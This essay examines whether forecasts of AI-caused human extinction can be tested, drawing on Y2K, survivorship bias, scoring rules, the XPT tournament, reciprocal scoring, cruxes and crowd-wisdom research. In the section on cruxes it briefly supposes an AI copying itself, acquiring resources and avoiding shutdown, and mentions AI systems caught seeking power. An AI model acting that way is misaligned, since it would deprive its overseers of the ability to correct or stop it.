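A predicted disaster may fail to happen because people act to prevent it. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People now cite the Year 2000 problem both as a false alarm and as proof that warnings work.

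The quiet New Year's Day in 2000 doesn't show whether Y2K repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated, because it is consistent with both. Some countries started repairs late and spent little, and they had few serious failures too, which suggests that at least some of the spending was unnecessary. But many of them relied less on computers, and they could use software that others had already repaired. The fairest reading is probably that the fault was real, the repairs prevented a good deal of disruption, and the predictions of collapse were exaggerated.

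A warning of this type is a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts. Once people act, the condition no longer holds, so the forecast is neither right nor wrong. This is also true of some of the environmental warnings of the 1970s. Rich countries required factories to filter their waste, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Landau-Taylor credits industry's ability to solve its problems, but industry solved several of them because governments required it to.

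This defence is open to abuse, since anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim to have prevented it. Ehrlich can't use it because he wrote that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs", so preventing them would also have proved him wrong. If a treaty slows AI development and nothing terrible happens, both sides will claim to have been right. They could avoid that argument by stating now what they expect with and without a treaty.

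Landau-Taylor's history has about seven predicted technological dooms before AI, depending on how one divides them. A formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next prediction comes true as (s + 1) / (n + 2), where n is the number of past cases and s is the number that came true. If all seven are fair comparisons, none came true, and we know nothing else, the estimate is one in nine, or about 11%.

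The formula shows that seven failed predictions are too few to make the chance of the eighth coming true negligible. Its 11% figure is still unsuitable as a forecast, because the formula starts from complete ignorance and the seven cases overlap. Getting down to 1% would take 98 failures in a row. Someone could easily find that many by including religious prophecies, but the longer the list, the less its cases resemble AI. A preacher's calculation from the Book of Revelation, for example, has little in common with a physicist's worry about a bomb.

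The comparison also assumes that the danger stays the same. Landau-Taylor himself points out that technology's power to destroy has grown, so we must be closer to a technological apocalypse than people were in 1918. He adds that we can't tell from this whether to fear one in five years or five hundred.

If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who examines the record will therefore find that all such predictions have failed, whether the danger was tiny or enormous.

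The failure of past predictions of doom does not show that the dangers were unreal, because only survivors can look back on them. If 1,000 planets had civilisations like ours, and a new technology had an even chance of killing everyone on half of them and was harmless on the rest, about 750 civilisations would survive. Historians on all of those planets could truthfully write that predictions of doom had always been wrong, even though the technology had been dangerous on a third of them.

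The record is still some evidence of safety. Half of the planets were dangerous before the technology arrived, but only a third of the planets with survivors were. A survivor who reasons this way should feel somewhat safer for having survived, but not nearly as safe as an unbroken run of failed prophecies suggests. Philosophers disagree about whether survival justifies even that much reassurance, since nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative.

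The problem is also limited to extinction. Famines, wars and epidemics leave plenty of witnesses, and so would an AI disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, so the record of such events is usable evidence. Wars and plagues have killed huge shares of a population without ending civilisation, which gives some support to the view that civilisation is hard to destroy.

These corrections leave a weaker argument. People have often believed on poor evidence that an apocalypse was approaching, so the popularity of the belief is a bad reason to share it. Predictions with near dates have done particularly badly, which is a good reason to doubt a confident claim that AI will kill everyone by 2030 until its author justifies the date. But this record hardly affects an estimate of a 5% chance by 2100.

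### When the date passes

As time passed, Ehrlich changed "the 1970s" in the opening of his book to "the 1970s and 1980s", and long afterwards he still defended the book as fundamentally right. Landau-Taylor thinks most ordinary believers instead slowly stop thinking about the prediction, without ever announcing that they were wrong.

In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a famous study of failed prediction, the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who expected a great flood in December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. They reported that when neither came, the most committed members believed more firmly than before and began to look for converts. People have used the story ever since to explain why failed predictions don't discourage believers.

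In 2025 Thomas Kelly challenged this account after reading newly unsealed papers from the researchers' archives. He argues that the group was already seeking converts before the date, and that its members gave up the belief soon after it. He also found that the researchers, who had joined the group under false pretences, influenced what happened. If Kelly is right, the best-known case of believers doubling down is closer to the quiet loss of interest that Landau-Taylor describes.

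## Can a forecast of extinction be checked before its date?

Suppose one person puts the chance of human extinction at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The first then gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving the year, and the second gives it 99.9%. If humanity survives, the evidence favours the second forecast by 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009 to 1. After ten years of survival the ratio is about 1.1 to 1, and it takes about 254 years to reach 10 to 1.

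At 1% a year, humanity has a 52% chance of dying out by the end of 2100, and at 0.1% a year it has a 7% chance. Yet if humanity survives until then, the evidence will favour the lower forecast by only about 2 to 1. Some real disagreements are even harder to settle. The median specialist in the XPT put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. If it hasn't happened by then, the evidence will favour the superforecaster's estimate by only 1.03 to 1.

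Waiting is a better test of forecasts that combine a high probability with a near date. If one person gives extinction a 70% chance within three years and another gives it 1%, humanity's survival through those years favours the second forecast by 3.3 to 1. Survival would hardly count against an estimate of 5% by 2100.

These figures are based on survival alone. Each year we also learn more about what AI systems can do and how governments respond, which could be much stronger evidence than survival. But this evidence can settle a disagreement only if both sides agree beforehand on what it would mean.

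### Bets, markets and scores

People often test a confident prediction by asking for a bet, but a contract that pays $100 if humanity goes extinct is worthless because no one would be alive to collect. Even someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone has no reason to pay a dollar for it, and someone who thinks extinction is unlikely will be willing to sell it. Its price will stay close to zero whatever they believe, so a low price is no evidence that the risk is low.

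The sceptic could pay first, giving the worried person $100 now, and she would repay a larger sum in ten years if they are both still alive. At 7% interest, an ordinary loan of $100 would come to $197 after ten years. If she sees a 10% chance of extinction by then, she should agree to repay up to $219. Only the extra $22 reflects her belief about extinction, and a lender might want that much just to cover the risk that she goes broke. If she thought the chance was 50%, she should agree to repay up to $393, which would be a real test of her sincerity. Like waiting, this bet works best on extreme forecasts.

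Scoring rules also fail to reward honest forecasts of extinction. The Brier score, where lower is better, normally encourages forecasters to state the probability they believe, because they expect to be penalized for stating one that is too high or too low. But nobody will record a score after extinction. A forecaster who gives extinction a probability of q can therefore only ever receive the score for survival, which is q², so she gets the best score by stating zero, whatever she believes.

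According to Alexander's *The extinction tournament*, the XPT's organisers got around this by paying participants mostly for other things, such as persuading others, forecasting intermediate events like a limited nuclear exchange, and guessing what other people would guess. For extinction, they relied on people with good records to answer honestly. That seems reasonable, but it means the tournament's most quoted numbers had the weakest incentives behind them.

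A distant date discourages betting even when people will be around to collect their winnings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* considers a market on whether America will have a higher GDP than China in 2100. Few people would lock up their money for eighty years, since even doubling it would return less than 1% a year. One suggested solution is a chain of short markets. In 2095, traders would bet on the real outcome. In 2090, they would bet on what the 2095 price will be, and so on back to the present, so that nobody has to wait more than five years.

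A chain of prediction markets, each forecasting the next one's price, might work for GDP but not for extinction. Nobody in 2095 would buy a contract that pays out only if everyone dies, so its price would be near zero. Traders in 2090 would foresee this and bid the price down to match, as would traders in every earlier market.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

If a forecast of extinction can't be tested with time or money, it has to be judged by how the forecaster arrived at it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the open release of AI models because of a 10% risk therefore has to be able to explain the 10%. It could point to similar past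 cases, a tested theory or the forecaster's proven skill, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available.

**The first premise is that there is no suitable reference class.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for insurance. Political events are harder to classify. In 2015 no country had left the euro, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons helps estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

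Defenders of forecasting reply that governments have to plan for many dangers without a good reference class. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, but officials still need to judge which moves would make another use more likely. Putting a number on the danger makes people say what would raise or lower it, and lets others track how the number changes. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Its forecasters put the chance at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

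This is a good argument for making forecasts, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose outside public policy. It is a weaker defense of any particular figure for extinction. The Ukraine question resolved within eleven weeks, so we know the crowd was right to raise its forecast. If the typical p(doom) rises from 5% to 15%, there will be no event like the invasion from which to judge whether forecasters were following the evidence or each other.

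**The second premise is that there is no tested theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids although no large one has struck in recorded history. They have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how frequency falls as size increases, and data from nuclear tests helps them estimate how large an impact it would take to ruin global agriculture. Nothing like this exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far shakier than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address loss of control.

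Even plentiful data may not help much. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* uses the example of terrorism. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and how often attacks that deadly occur. Extending the trend line to the death of all of humanity gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction over the next fifty years. But the recorded attacks span about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extension covers another seven. If the line curved down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times smaller.

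Forecasters without a theory often divide a catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six stages with an even chance of surviving each. Trump won the nomination, and the stages were probably connected, since a candidate strong enough to survive the early ones was more likely to survive the rest. With a 50% chance at the first stage and 80% at each later one, the forecast would have been 16%. A forecast of AI extinction built from steps is at least as sensitive to how the steps are connected.

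Defenders answer that everyone needs a model of some kind. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a claim about the future, and it is fair to ask by how much. Governments also have to divide their attention between well-understood dangers that are very unlikely and poorly understood ones that may be much larger, and they can't work out how to do that from a solid estimate of asteroid risk. This seems right, but it shows only that policymakers have to use judgement, which they can do without treating a figure of 3% as a measurement.

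**The third premise is that nobody has shown skill at this kind of forecast.** Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only ask to be trusted because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we wouldn't believe someone who announced that aliens were about to land just because they were good at predicting elections, since the two subjects are too different. They also read the reasons that the XPT's participants gave, and found speculation that anyone might offer. One reason was that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster, and wipe out humanity by accident.

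Narayanan and Kapoor also make a statistical argument about rare events, using two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always states that probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the first forecaster was 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of exaggerating tiny risks.

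That conclusion is too strong. So many questions are needed partly because the two forecasters answer different ones, so chance in which events happen outweighs the small difference between them, and partly because only one question in a hundred is about an event rare enough to matter. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough with either score. A researcher could therefore detect a forecaster who habitually says 1% when the truth is one in a million. But it would be hard to find a thousand independent questions about such unlikely events with known outcomes, and then to show that the habit carries over to extinction.

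Defenders of forecasting also point to questions about AI that resolve sooner. Someone who has been repeatedly surprised by AI progress is less believable when she calls the danger hype, and someone who has predicted it well probably understands something about how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can show skill at forecasting AI milestones, but they and their critics disagree about whether that skill extends to forecasting extinction. The XPT has produced some data on this.

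### Unreliable in which direction?

If these probabilities are unreliable, low ones are too. One reader of the essay asked how its authors could be so unsure of the risk and still state that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. The reader agreed that policies should be worth having even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also be worth having if it is high.

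Narayanan and Kapoor answer a version of this in a footnote, arguing that people who rely on high estimates to restrict others' freedom have the burden of justifying them. This is a defensible rule for deciding what governments may do, but it isn't a reason to believe that the risk is low, just as an acquittal doesn't prove innocence. A reader who accepts their argument should be as skeptical of an estimate of one in a million as of an estimate of 10%.

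They also suspect that most of the errors make the estimates too high. People go into AI research because they believe it can change the world, and people who already worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The XPT gives this some support. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader quotes the organisers' figures that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. Another notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggests that the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, though nobody has tested this.

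Modesty can also inflate an estimate. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within fifty years. He feels it would be arrogant to be 99% sure it won't happen, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. titotal also lists biases that can lower an estimate, such as expecting the future to resemble the present and avoiding frightening information.

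Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to scoring is weaker. They argue that the logarithmic score penalizes a missed disaster so heavily that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of her range. In fact, she should report the average of the range. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, the average is about 3.4%, far above the middle value. This reflects her beliefs accurately, because she sees a one in three chance that the risk is 10%.

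They say they would trust superforecasters if they had to trust anyone, because past research found them better than specialists. The XPT's near-term scores don't support that finding, least of all on AI.

### What the XPT found about the long run

The XPT's long-run forecasts are the most careful that anyone has collected from both groups. These are the medians for 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
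|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Forecasts differ much more within each group than the medians differ between groups. Among AI experts, a quarter put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 0.25% or less and a quarter put it at 12% or more. Those two figures differ nearly fifty-fold, while the medians of the specialists and superforecasters differ only about eightfold.

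The gap between the groups, in percentage points, was largest for AI, but the reason may not be specific to AI. Readers of the XPT announcement compared the median forecasts of extinction by nuclear war, 0.55% for specialists and 0.074% for superforecasters. The ratio is about seven, close to the ratio for AI. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement about AI is probably about how fragile humanity is.

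Karger and colleagues report in their peer-reviewed paper on the tournament that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suggest that people more freely seek evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of embarrassing feedback. That could well be part of the reason, but the pattern alone doesn't show bias, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it surpasses humans would also make ordinary short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones.

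The organisers hoped to find out whether people's accuracy about the near future was related to their views about the far future. Based on the 38 questions resolved so far, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the two.

If all 169 participants had answered every question, the margin of error on each correlation would be about 0.15 in either direction. With a result like this, that would be enough to rule out a strong link between people's scores and their fears. It is hard to argue, for example, that either the worried participants or the calm ones were simply bad forecasters.

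A correlation near zero wouldn't rule out a moderate link between fear and skill, because a score on 38 questions is partly luck. If the true correlation were 0.3 but luck accounted for four-fifths of the variation in scores, the correlation between fear and scores would be only about 0.13, which would be hard to distinguish from zero. The margin of error is also wider than 0.15, because participants dropped out.

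A correlation of zero could also result from two real effects cancelling out. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A participant who habitually gives low probabilities would do well on those, and would probably give a low figure for extinction too. The specialists, who were more worried, did better on the AI questions. If both effects were present, the overall correlation could be near zero even though accuracy on AI alone was related to concern about AI, but four AI benchmarks are too few to test this.

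The tournament also has questions that resolve in 2030 and 2050, so researchers can then check whether people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over eight or twenty-eight. If they don't, a good short-term record will be very weak evidence of accuracy on this subject. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Long-Term Forecasting*, a critique of the tournament, argues that conclusive evidence on accuracy should come before any policy advice based on such forecasts. Meeting that standard would take decades, so policymakers will need some other basis for deciding whether to act.

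### Paying people to predict each other

Researchers can compare a forecast with other forecasts before the outcome is known. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing forecasters with strong records into two separate teams. Each forecaster's prize falls with the square of the distance between her forecast and the other team's median. The organisers can pay her within days, even if the question is about the next century.

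The method depends on what she expects the other team to do. If they are all trying to work out the truth, then her best guess of their median is her own best estimate of the truth. In a simplified model, she wants to make this quantity as large as possible:

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − C(e)

Here f is her forecast, θ is the true answer and m is the average forecast of the others. α measures how much she cares about being right, π is the prize for matching the others, and C(e) is the cost of her effort. Her best choice of f is an average of what she expects θ and m to be, weighted by α and π. If everyone receives unbiased evidence, she expects both to equal the estimate her own evidence supports, so she reports that estimate. A bigger prize also gives her more reason to gather better evidence.

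This method relies heavily on the assumption that the evidence is unbiased. If everyone has read the same books and this pushes all their estimates up by ten percentage points, each forecaster will correctly expect the others' estimates to be close to her own. They will all win prizes, and the scores won't show the ten-point error. The scores also won't show an error if everyone's estimates are ten times too low.

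Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can do just as well by agreeing on a lazy answer. In an example from Karger, Monrad and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work, and they win only if all three match. Any of the three answers is stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, 500 million is the only sensible answer.

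Forecasters can study AI carefully and still disagree widely, as the XPT's participants did after months of argument. If they are scored against another team's median, someone who believes the risk is 20% but expects that median to be 1% will score better by saying 1%. Karger and colleagues answer that such a forecaster has no reason to expect bias from people with excellent records. But those records come from short-term questions, and she may believe that the other forecasters are excellent at predicting elections but wrong about AI.

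A forecaster also has a reason to ignore information that only she has. The proposed remedy is large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on an answer in advance, but organisers can make this harder by keeping the teams anonymous. These problems are fairly ordinary for a tournament, but shared error is much more serious because no change to the rules would reveal it.

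The evidence that reciprocal scoring works comes from questions with known answers. In June 2021 Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. One group could win a bonus for accuracy, a second could win one for coming close to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third had no incentive to be accurate. The median error, on a standardised scale where lower is better, was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group but better than the third.

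So rewarding people for predicting what good forecasters will say is nearly as good an incentive as rewarding them for predicting events, at least a few weeks ahead and on subjects with plenty of data. In a second study, two teams made similar estimates of how many American lives various pandemic policies would save, which nobody can ever check directly. According to Astral Codex Ten, the ranking of the policies was roughly plausible compared with the best published research, but the forecasters could have found that research and copied it. Neither study tested anything like a question on which the experts disagree by a factor of a hundred.

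Karger and colleagues called such measures a "silver standard" when they proposed using them for existential risk, and advised treating them warily, as imperfect substitutes for real outcomes. They also suggested asking forecasters two questions each time, one for their own view and one for their guess about the other team. Forecasters with unusual opinions can then state them without losing the prize. The drawback is that forecasters aren't rewarded for their own views, which are what people want to know.

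Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that future estimates may move closer together simply because the XPT's medians are now public. This would look like growing agreement, but anyone who wants to guess what other forecasters will say can start from 3% or 0.38% and adjust a little.

In the XPT, the people who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is better evidence about how well people judge others' views than about the risk of extinction. The participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. People often assume that others think as they do, and anyone with an extreme opinion who does this will guess badly, whether or not the opinion is correct. Accuracy about the real world was not linked to lower probabilities in the same way.

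### Looking for questions that would change minds

The other way to avoid waiting is to find a crux, an earlier question whose answer would change what people think about the later one. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how the eleven sceptics and eleven worried people in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project looked for cruxes about AI.

The organisers had chosen the participants because they disagreed. The sceptics had all put AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT, and the worried participants seemed likely to give existential catastrophe more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project and is a major funder of work on AI risk, had recommended many of the worried group. The medians therefore describe two selected groups and don't show what experts and forecasters in general think.

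For this project, existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive or almost no world economy for at least a million years. The two groups read background material, argued online and met in pairs for video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view.

| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
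| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |

Even the small changes in the table had little to do with the arguments. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously since the release of GPT-4. By the end, each group could describe the other's reasoning well, so a simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The strict definition doesn't explain it either. When the organisers asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within any five-year period before 2100, the median was 32% in the worried group and 1% among the sceptics.

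The two groups also agreed that there was about a 90% chance of AI outperforming people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

A crux is a question that splits a forecast into two, one for each answer. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly good crux for one person, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some reassuring development by 2030 at 20%. If the development happens, her forecast will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her forecast will rise to 29.7%. The weighted average, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, must equal her current 25%, because anyone who already expects to become less worried should be less worried now. The question is more useful the further apart the two forecasts are.

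The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions whose answers could bring the sceptics' and the worried group's views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If testers found this, the sceptics would worry more, because they distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. If testers didn't, the worried group would relax somewhat, because years of progress would have passed without such a finding.

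The organisers expected the answer to the best crux question to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. Ten independent questions of the same strength might close about half the gap, but the questions are likely to overlap. For example, an AI that can copy itself can probably also write and run its own software, so discovering the second ability would narrow the gap less than discovering the first.

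Better cruxes may exist. The Forecasting Research Institute invited readers to find them, but pointed out that people who disagree this much are unlikely to have a single question that would settle the matter, because if they had one, they would already disagree less. The worried group's best questions were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Progress in many AI abilities and near-term economic effects were weak cruxes for both groups, so by the participants' own account, most news about a more capable model or a booming AI company should barely change an estimate of extinction risk.

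One strong crux for each group was whether their peers would change their minds. This could be sensible, because a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. It could also mean that people wait for their own side's approval. If everyone waits for the others, the group may keep its view long after the evidence has changed.

Cruxes make a forecaster accountable for something before 2100, though they can't show that 20% or 0.12% is right. If someone wrote in 2023 that a certain discovery would triple her estimate, and the estimate doesn't change when the discovery comes, she has shown that it didn't depend on the reasons she gave. The same goes for a sceptic who asks for a demonstration and then dismisses it.

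The gap may also matter less for policy than its size suggests. Several of the sceptics thought their own figures were alarmingly high. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", one wrote, and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying than to a 25% chance. Someone who reasons that way can decide which policies to support without knowing which group is right, although a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.0001% might decide differently.

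## How much does it mean that many people agree?

When nobody can check a forecast yet, people often judge it by how many others share it. This can work very well when those people judge independently and know the subject. At a farmers' fair, the scientist Francis Galton collected 784 independent guesses at the weight of a slaughtered ox from farmers who knew a lot about oxen. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, the median was closer to the truth than any single guess. But people who forecast AI catastrophe have often read one another's work first, and none of them has ever seen an AI catastrophe.

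### Why an average can beat the people in it

Suppose three people guess 5, 10 and 30, and the true value is 10. Their average is 15, so the crowd's squared error is 5² = 25. The individual squared errors are 25, 0 and 400, which average 141.7. The guesses differ from their own average by 10, 5 and 15, and the average of the squares of those differences, 116.7, is the crowd's diversity.

crowd error = average individual error − diversity

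25 = 141.7 − 116.7

For any set of guesses, the average squared error equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of the guesses. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) call this the diversity prediction theorem in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. Each person's error is the difference between their guess and the group's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. If you square these sums and average them, the cross terms cancel because the differences from the average add up to zero.

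Diversity can't be negative, so a crowd's error is never larger than the average error of its members. But it can easily be larger than the error of the best member, who in this case guessed exactly right. Averaging is therefore most useful when you can't tell who the best member is.

More diversity doesn't always make the crowd more accurate. If the third person had guessed 60 instead of 30, diversity would have risen from 116.7 to 616.7, but the crowd's error would have risen too, from 25 to 225. Averaging works when people's mistakes fall on both sides of the truth and partly cancel out, but if everyone guesses too high, the average will be too high.

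### A thousand people who count as five

People who learn about a subject from the same source tend to make the same mistakes. If n people are equally accurate on average, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, their average is only as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of a thousand people have a correlation of 0.2, their average forecast is about as reliable as the average of five independent forecasts (1,000 / 200.8). A correlation of 0.2 means that a fifth of the variance in each person's error comes from something they all share, such as a book they have all read. Averaging a thousand answers removes nearly all of the personal part of the error and none of the shared part.

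| People | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number of independent opinions can never exceed 1/r, where r is the average correlation between people's errors, however many people are included. After the first hundred opinions, another nine hundred from people with the same sources add almost nothing, but a few from people with different sources could add a lot.

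Quinnipiac's 1,202 respondents are enough to show fairly precisely what Americans think about AI. But as evidence of how dangerous AI is, their answers may count as only a handful of independent opinions.

Nobody can calculate r for forecasts of extinction, because the errors aren't known. Questions that have already resolved show that shared errors can be large. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups in the XPT underestimated AI progress. Taking the median made the tournament's forecasts more accurate overall, but it can't correct an error that most of the group made in the same direction.

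How to combine people's probabilities also depends on whether they used the same evidence. Suppose two people would both have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% before looking into it, and both now say 10%. If they changed their minds because they read the same book, their combined estimate should still be 10%. If they found entirely separate evidence, each piece raised the odds 11-fold, from 1:99 to 1:9. Together the two pieces raise the odds 121-fold, which gives a probability of about 55%. Likewise, if separate evidence had lowered both people's estimates from 1% to 0.1%, their combined estimate should be about 0.01%.

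The Good Judgment Project relied on this reasoning when it pushed its combined forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) applies a related idea to AI systems by giving each one a different part of the evidence and having them exchange reasons. Pushing p(doom) figures towards the extremes in this way would be risky, because the people who give them share so much of their evidence.

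### How a crowd can end up following two people

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the information cascade, in which sensible people ignore their own information and copy those who went before. Suppose people take turns announcing whether a warning is sound. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and hears the earlier verdicts but not the clues behind them.

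1. Dana's clue suggests that the warning is sound, so she says "sound".
2. Emil's clue suggests the same, so he says "sound" too.
3. Farah's clue suggests that the warning is unsound. But she can work out what Dana's and Emil's clues were, and two clues outweigh one, so she says "sound".
4. Goran realises that Farah would have said "sound" whatever her clue was, so he learns nothing from her. He has only Dana's and Emil's verdicts to go on, and he says "sound" whatever his own clue suggests.

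Everyone after Goran is in the same position, so a thousand people can agree based on only two clues. If the first two people disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. Assuming that people follow their own clue when the evidence is evenly balanced, the crowd will settle on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. A majority vote of just five people who hadn't heard one another would do about equally well, and a vote of a thousand such people would almost never be wrong.

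The cascade in this example still reaches the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a person who relies on her own clue. Learning that an opinion spread through a cascade is a reason to give less weight to the number of people who hold it, but not a reason to think it is false.

People who argue about AI usually give reasons for their conclusions, and sometimes probabilities. These reveal more of what they know than the conclusion alone would, which makes this kind of cascade less likely. The risk is greater when others can see only a repost or a signature.

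The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a different process, the availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, so others hear it more often. Copying the crowd can be reasonable when information is limited, but here people mistake familiarity for evidence. Lichtenberg notes that these cascades can start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts share a post first, and can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. Reassuring claims can spread the same way, including "it's only autocomplete," which is short and easy to repeat.

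### Does discussion make a crowd wiser?

Lorenz and colleagues tested what happens when people see one another's answers. They recruited 144 students in Zurich, divided them into groups of twelve, and asked them questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006. The students gave five estimates for each question and earned money for each one that came close. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing, depending on the question.

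When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. The true value also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident. Someone who consulted such a group could easily mistake its agreement for accuracy.

The paper's title makes the result sound worse than it was. If diversity falls and the crowd's error stays about the same, the average individual error must fall too. So the students benefited from seeing other answers, but an outside observer could no longer tell from the spread of answers how uncertain the group had been.

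The choice of average also made a large difference in the experiment. The true number of murders was 198, but the ordinary average of the first guesses was 838, because a few people guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which averages on a logarithmic scale, was 174. For two forecasts of 10% and 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric mean is 1%.

*The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) uses the diversity theorem to show that social influence helps a crowd if it reduces individual error by more than it reduces diversity. Exchanging reasons may help more than exchanging numbers. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014), students discussed 16 factual questions online in groups of eight to ten, for 90 seconds per question. Their estimates after discussion were significantly more accurate than their first ones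 on 12 of the questions. Students who answered twice without discussion didn't improve on any. But these results measure individual accuracy, which also improved in the Zurich study, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

In a much larger experiment, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate things like the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then had one minute to agree on an answer in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's initial answers. On questions the groups didn't discuss, answering a second time reduced the error by less than 3%.

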